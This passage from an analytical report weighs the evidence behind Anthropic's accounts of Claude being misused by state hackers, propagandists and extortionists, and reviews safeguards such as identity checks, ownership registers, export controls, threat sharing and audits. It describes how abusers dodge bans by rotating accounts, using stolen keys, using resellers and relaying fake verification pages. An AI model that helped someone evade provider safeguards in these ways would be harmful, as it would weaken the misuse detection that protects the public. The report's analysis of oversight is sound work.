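Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations, but everyone else still has to trust Anthropic. Klein also told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was the human work of building the software that directed Claude. He estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. His estimate of uplift is useful because he saw the records, but he did not explain how he reached it.

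The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anyone who wanted to look Chinese could keep the same hours. Klein said he had other evidence but could not disclose it.

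Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run a private one. She suggested that they wanted publicity as a message to Washington. The later cases suggest that the hackers may simply have found Claude useful, since several users whom Anthropic links to Chinese state bodies chose it for dull office work that they had no reason to advertise.

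The September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about indicators by listing web domains, network addresses or fake accounts for many of the hacking, influence and fraud cases. It gives no comparable list for the weapons cases or Lakana 360, so the most serious claims are among the hardest to check.

By then critics were also questioning the company's motives. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to WHDH. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* mentions accusations that AI companies generate panic to show how powerful their models are. Ámbito's *Anthropic asegura haber detectado intentos de usar su inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports similar doubts about whether Anthropic's warnings were real or a way to compete with OpenAI. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check Anthropic's claims,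 but it doesn't show that they are false. Anthropic also named large companies such as Alibaba, which have the money and the motive to expose a false accusation.

### Independent confirmation

Outside sources partly support some of the September cases. In July 2026 Microsoft described the method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006. This supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not of Claude's role.

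Anthropic also banned an account that it connects to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The account's activity closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and reported on in 2023. The match is not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic's investigators could have read that report before reaching their conclusion.

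Propaganda is easier to check than weapons software because it is meant to be published. Anthropic found that one text Claude had written was identical to a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. Anyone can look up the post, but only Anthropic can show that Claude wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group also supported the general trend with its own findings on the misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, published two days before Anthropic's report.

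Press coverage adds less information than the number of articles suggests. PressAfrik's *Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement malien* (2026) repeats the account of Lakana 360 almost word for word. Retelling can also introduce errors. iAfrica's *AI Agents Used to Breach North African Government Database* states that Claude was used to profile opposition figures in Mali, whereas Anthropic says that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. It also presents a quotation about Kenyan tweets as if it were about the Democratic Republic of Congo.

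### Governments, courts and journalists

Governments can intercept messages and question prisoners, so they may know things that companies don't. But they also choose what to release, often while arguing for a policy. The anonymous US claim about DeepSeek's military work and the White House memo about Alibaba both came from a government that restricts Chinese access to technology, and neither included evidence that outsiders could test. A government's statement deserves more trust when it is inconvenient for that government, as when Russian prosecutors conceded that they had no direct evidence against the Spiderweb drivers.

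Court records are stronger because a defendant can challenge the evidence, but they arrive late. Christina Chapman was sentenced about two years after the FBI raided her home. She and Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty, so the details were never tested at trial. A guilty plea is still good evidence of what the defendant did, but much weaker evidence of what partners abroad did if they never appeared in court. An indictment presents only the prosecution's side.

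The reporters who covered Unit 8200 relied heavily on anonymous sources, whom readers cannot assess, but Microsoft's own records later supported some of their claims. Few cases are better confirmed, because Microsoft had a strong reason to hope the reporters were wrong.

### Why a lack of known cases proves little

When people are trying to hide something, the absence of known cases is informative only if investigators would probably have found one. Suppose that a country contains either no hidden AI weapons projects or five, and that an analyst initially puts the probability of five at 20%. If investigators have the same independent chance *p* of finding each project, the probability that they find none of the five is (1 − *p*)⁵. Bayes' rule then gives the analyst's revised estimate after a year with no discoveries:

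Revised probability = 0.2 × (1 − *p*)⁵ ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *p*)⁵ + 0.8]

| Chance of finding each project | Chance that all five stay hidden | Revised probability that the five exist |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

A year with no discovered cases is weak evidence against hidden projects if detection is poor, but nearly conclusive if detection is good. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has published a real detection rate for concealed military use of AI. The projects might also share a method of concealment that investigators don't know about. All five could then go undetected together, which would make a year with no discovered cases even weaker evidence.

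The probability falls in both rows, however. Finding nothing never makes hidden projects more likely, so it is a mistake to treat a lack of evidence as proof of skilful concealment. The initial 20% also needs its own evidence, such as a known motive, a suspicious purchase or a similar case elsewhere. An analyst without such evidence who starts at 0.1% should end up below 0.1%.

Unequal detection also distorts comparisons between known cases. If a provider catches 60% of careless users and 5% of careful ones, 10 careless users will produce about six published cases and 40 careful users will produce about two. Careless users will seem three times as common as careful ones when they are actually a quarter as common.

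### Identity checks on AI and cloud customers

A provider can ask customers for a passport or company documents and compare them with the payment details and location, so that a ban applies to a person and not just to an email address. This would hinder people like the Bangladeshi propagandist in Anthropic's report who rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic can already require identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

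The law has long required banks to identify their customers, but the rules for computing are weaker. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025.

The main weakness of identity checks is that criminals can obtain verified accounts. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist, ran software that passed automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces and stored the resulting accounts for later. The extortionist also sent victims to fake verification pages, which relayed a genuine check while the extortionist captured the documents and the verified session. People using stolen keys avoid the check altogether, and one verified reseller can serve dozens of hidden customers. Verifying a customer's identity also reveals little about their purpose. Israel's defence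 ministry, for example, was a customer in its own name.

Identity checks put users' privacy at risk, since stored passports can be stolen, and a dissident may have good reason not to give a name. They also drive some honest customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. For advanced biology, Anthropic wants to go further and offer its strongest abilities only to approved users, with some data retention. Scientists at little-known institutions could struggle to get approval. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are already making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. An approval scheme would require more of these judgments.

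### Registers of company owners

An ownership register records the people who ultimately own or control a company. A supplier or journalist can use it to find out that two apparently unrelated firms have the same owner. Such a register might have shown who was behind the proxy service that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

Access to company ownership records varies by country. The United States passed an ownership-reporting law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. Britain's register is public. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access on privacy grounds, and a 2024 EU law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists. Owners have reason to want privacy, because kidnappers and fraudsters can also use a public register.

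These registers mostly rely on what companies declare, and a hidden owner can pay somebody else to sign. They also list owners but not customers, so an accurate entry for Hao Global, whose name already included part of its owner's name, would not have shown where the chips were going.

### End-use checks on exports

Under established export law, an exporter can require the buyer to state who will use the goods and for what, and officials can visit the buyer before granting a licence or after delivery. American sellers may not proceed with a sale they know will break the rules, and deliberately ignoring warning signs is no defence. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

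A dishonest buyer can sign any certificate, so sellers have to investigate for themselves, as the chip maker did with the Thai servers. Such investigations take time, delay honest orders and are hard to justify for a single magnetometer. Government visits need the host country's cooperation, which China can withhold. The system also works poorly for AI accounts, because there are no physical goods to inspect and the customer can change the use with each request.

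### Sharing threat reports

Providers can warn one another about banned customers so that the same people do not move to another service. A tip from OpenAI about somebody who kept returning to its platform led Anthropic to a Kenyan account used to write political tweets in batches of 50. Sharing information also helps when an operation uses several companies' models, as the dating-app studio did, because each provider sees only part of it.

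Most of this sharing is voluntary. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange technical information about cyberattacks, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a short period. It was not written for cases like covert virology. The EU and California require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to officials, but developers would not normally have to report a banned customer whose weapon never worked.

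Distrust limits cooperation with governments. According to iAfrica, Karen Allen suggests in a piece for the Institute for Security Studies that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may signal a wider reluctance to cooperate. She adds that South African banks and government branches pass on warnings informally, and that a state coordination centre promised a decade ago still does not exist.

The main danger of sharing ban lists is that companies will repeat one another's mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a researcher as a weapons developer and the others copy the ban, that person could lose access to every major model without learning why. The reports may also contain customers' private messages. And companies could cite safety to exclude a rival's customers, so shared lists need an appeals process.

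### Outside audit

Independent auditors could read a random sample of a provider's investigations, including unpublished ones, and check whether the records support its conclusions. They could also open test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and count how many the provider catches. This would give an estimate of the provider's detection rate, at least for the methods the auditors imitated.

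No general law requires AI companies to open their misuse investigations to auditors. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, but this does not amount to a routine audit. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans but not to hire auditors. The review of the Hugging Face breach shows that voluntary access can work, although two evaluators and a colleague had only six days and had to rely on AI tools to read the transcripts.

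An auditor who depends on the company for payment and access may avoid harsh conclusions, and no auditor of a hosted service can see what people do with open-weight models. Audits also raise a serious privacy problem, because Anthropic's records include working passwords for a Russian government database and the personal details of people who did not know another company had forwarded their conversations. Removing names before an audit would protect these people but also remove some of the evidence of who the customer was.
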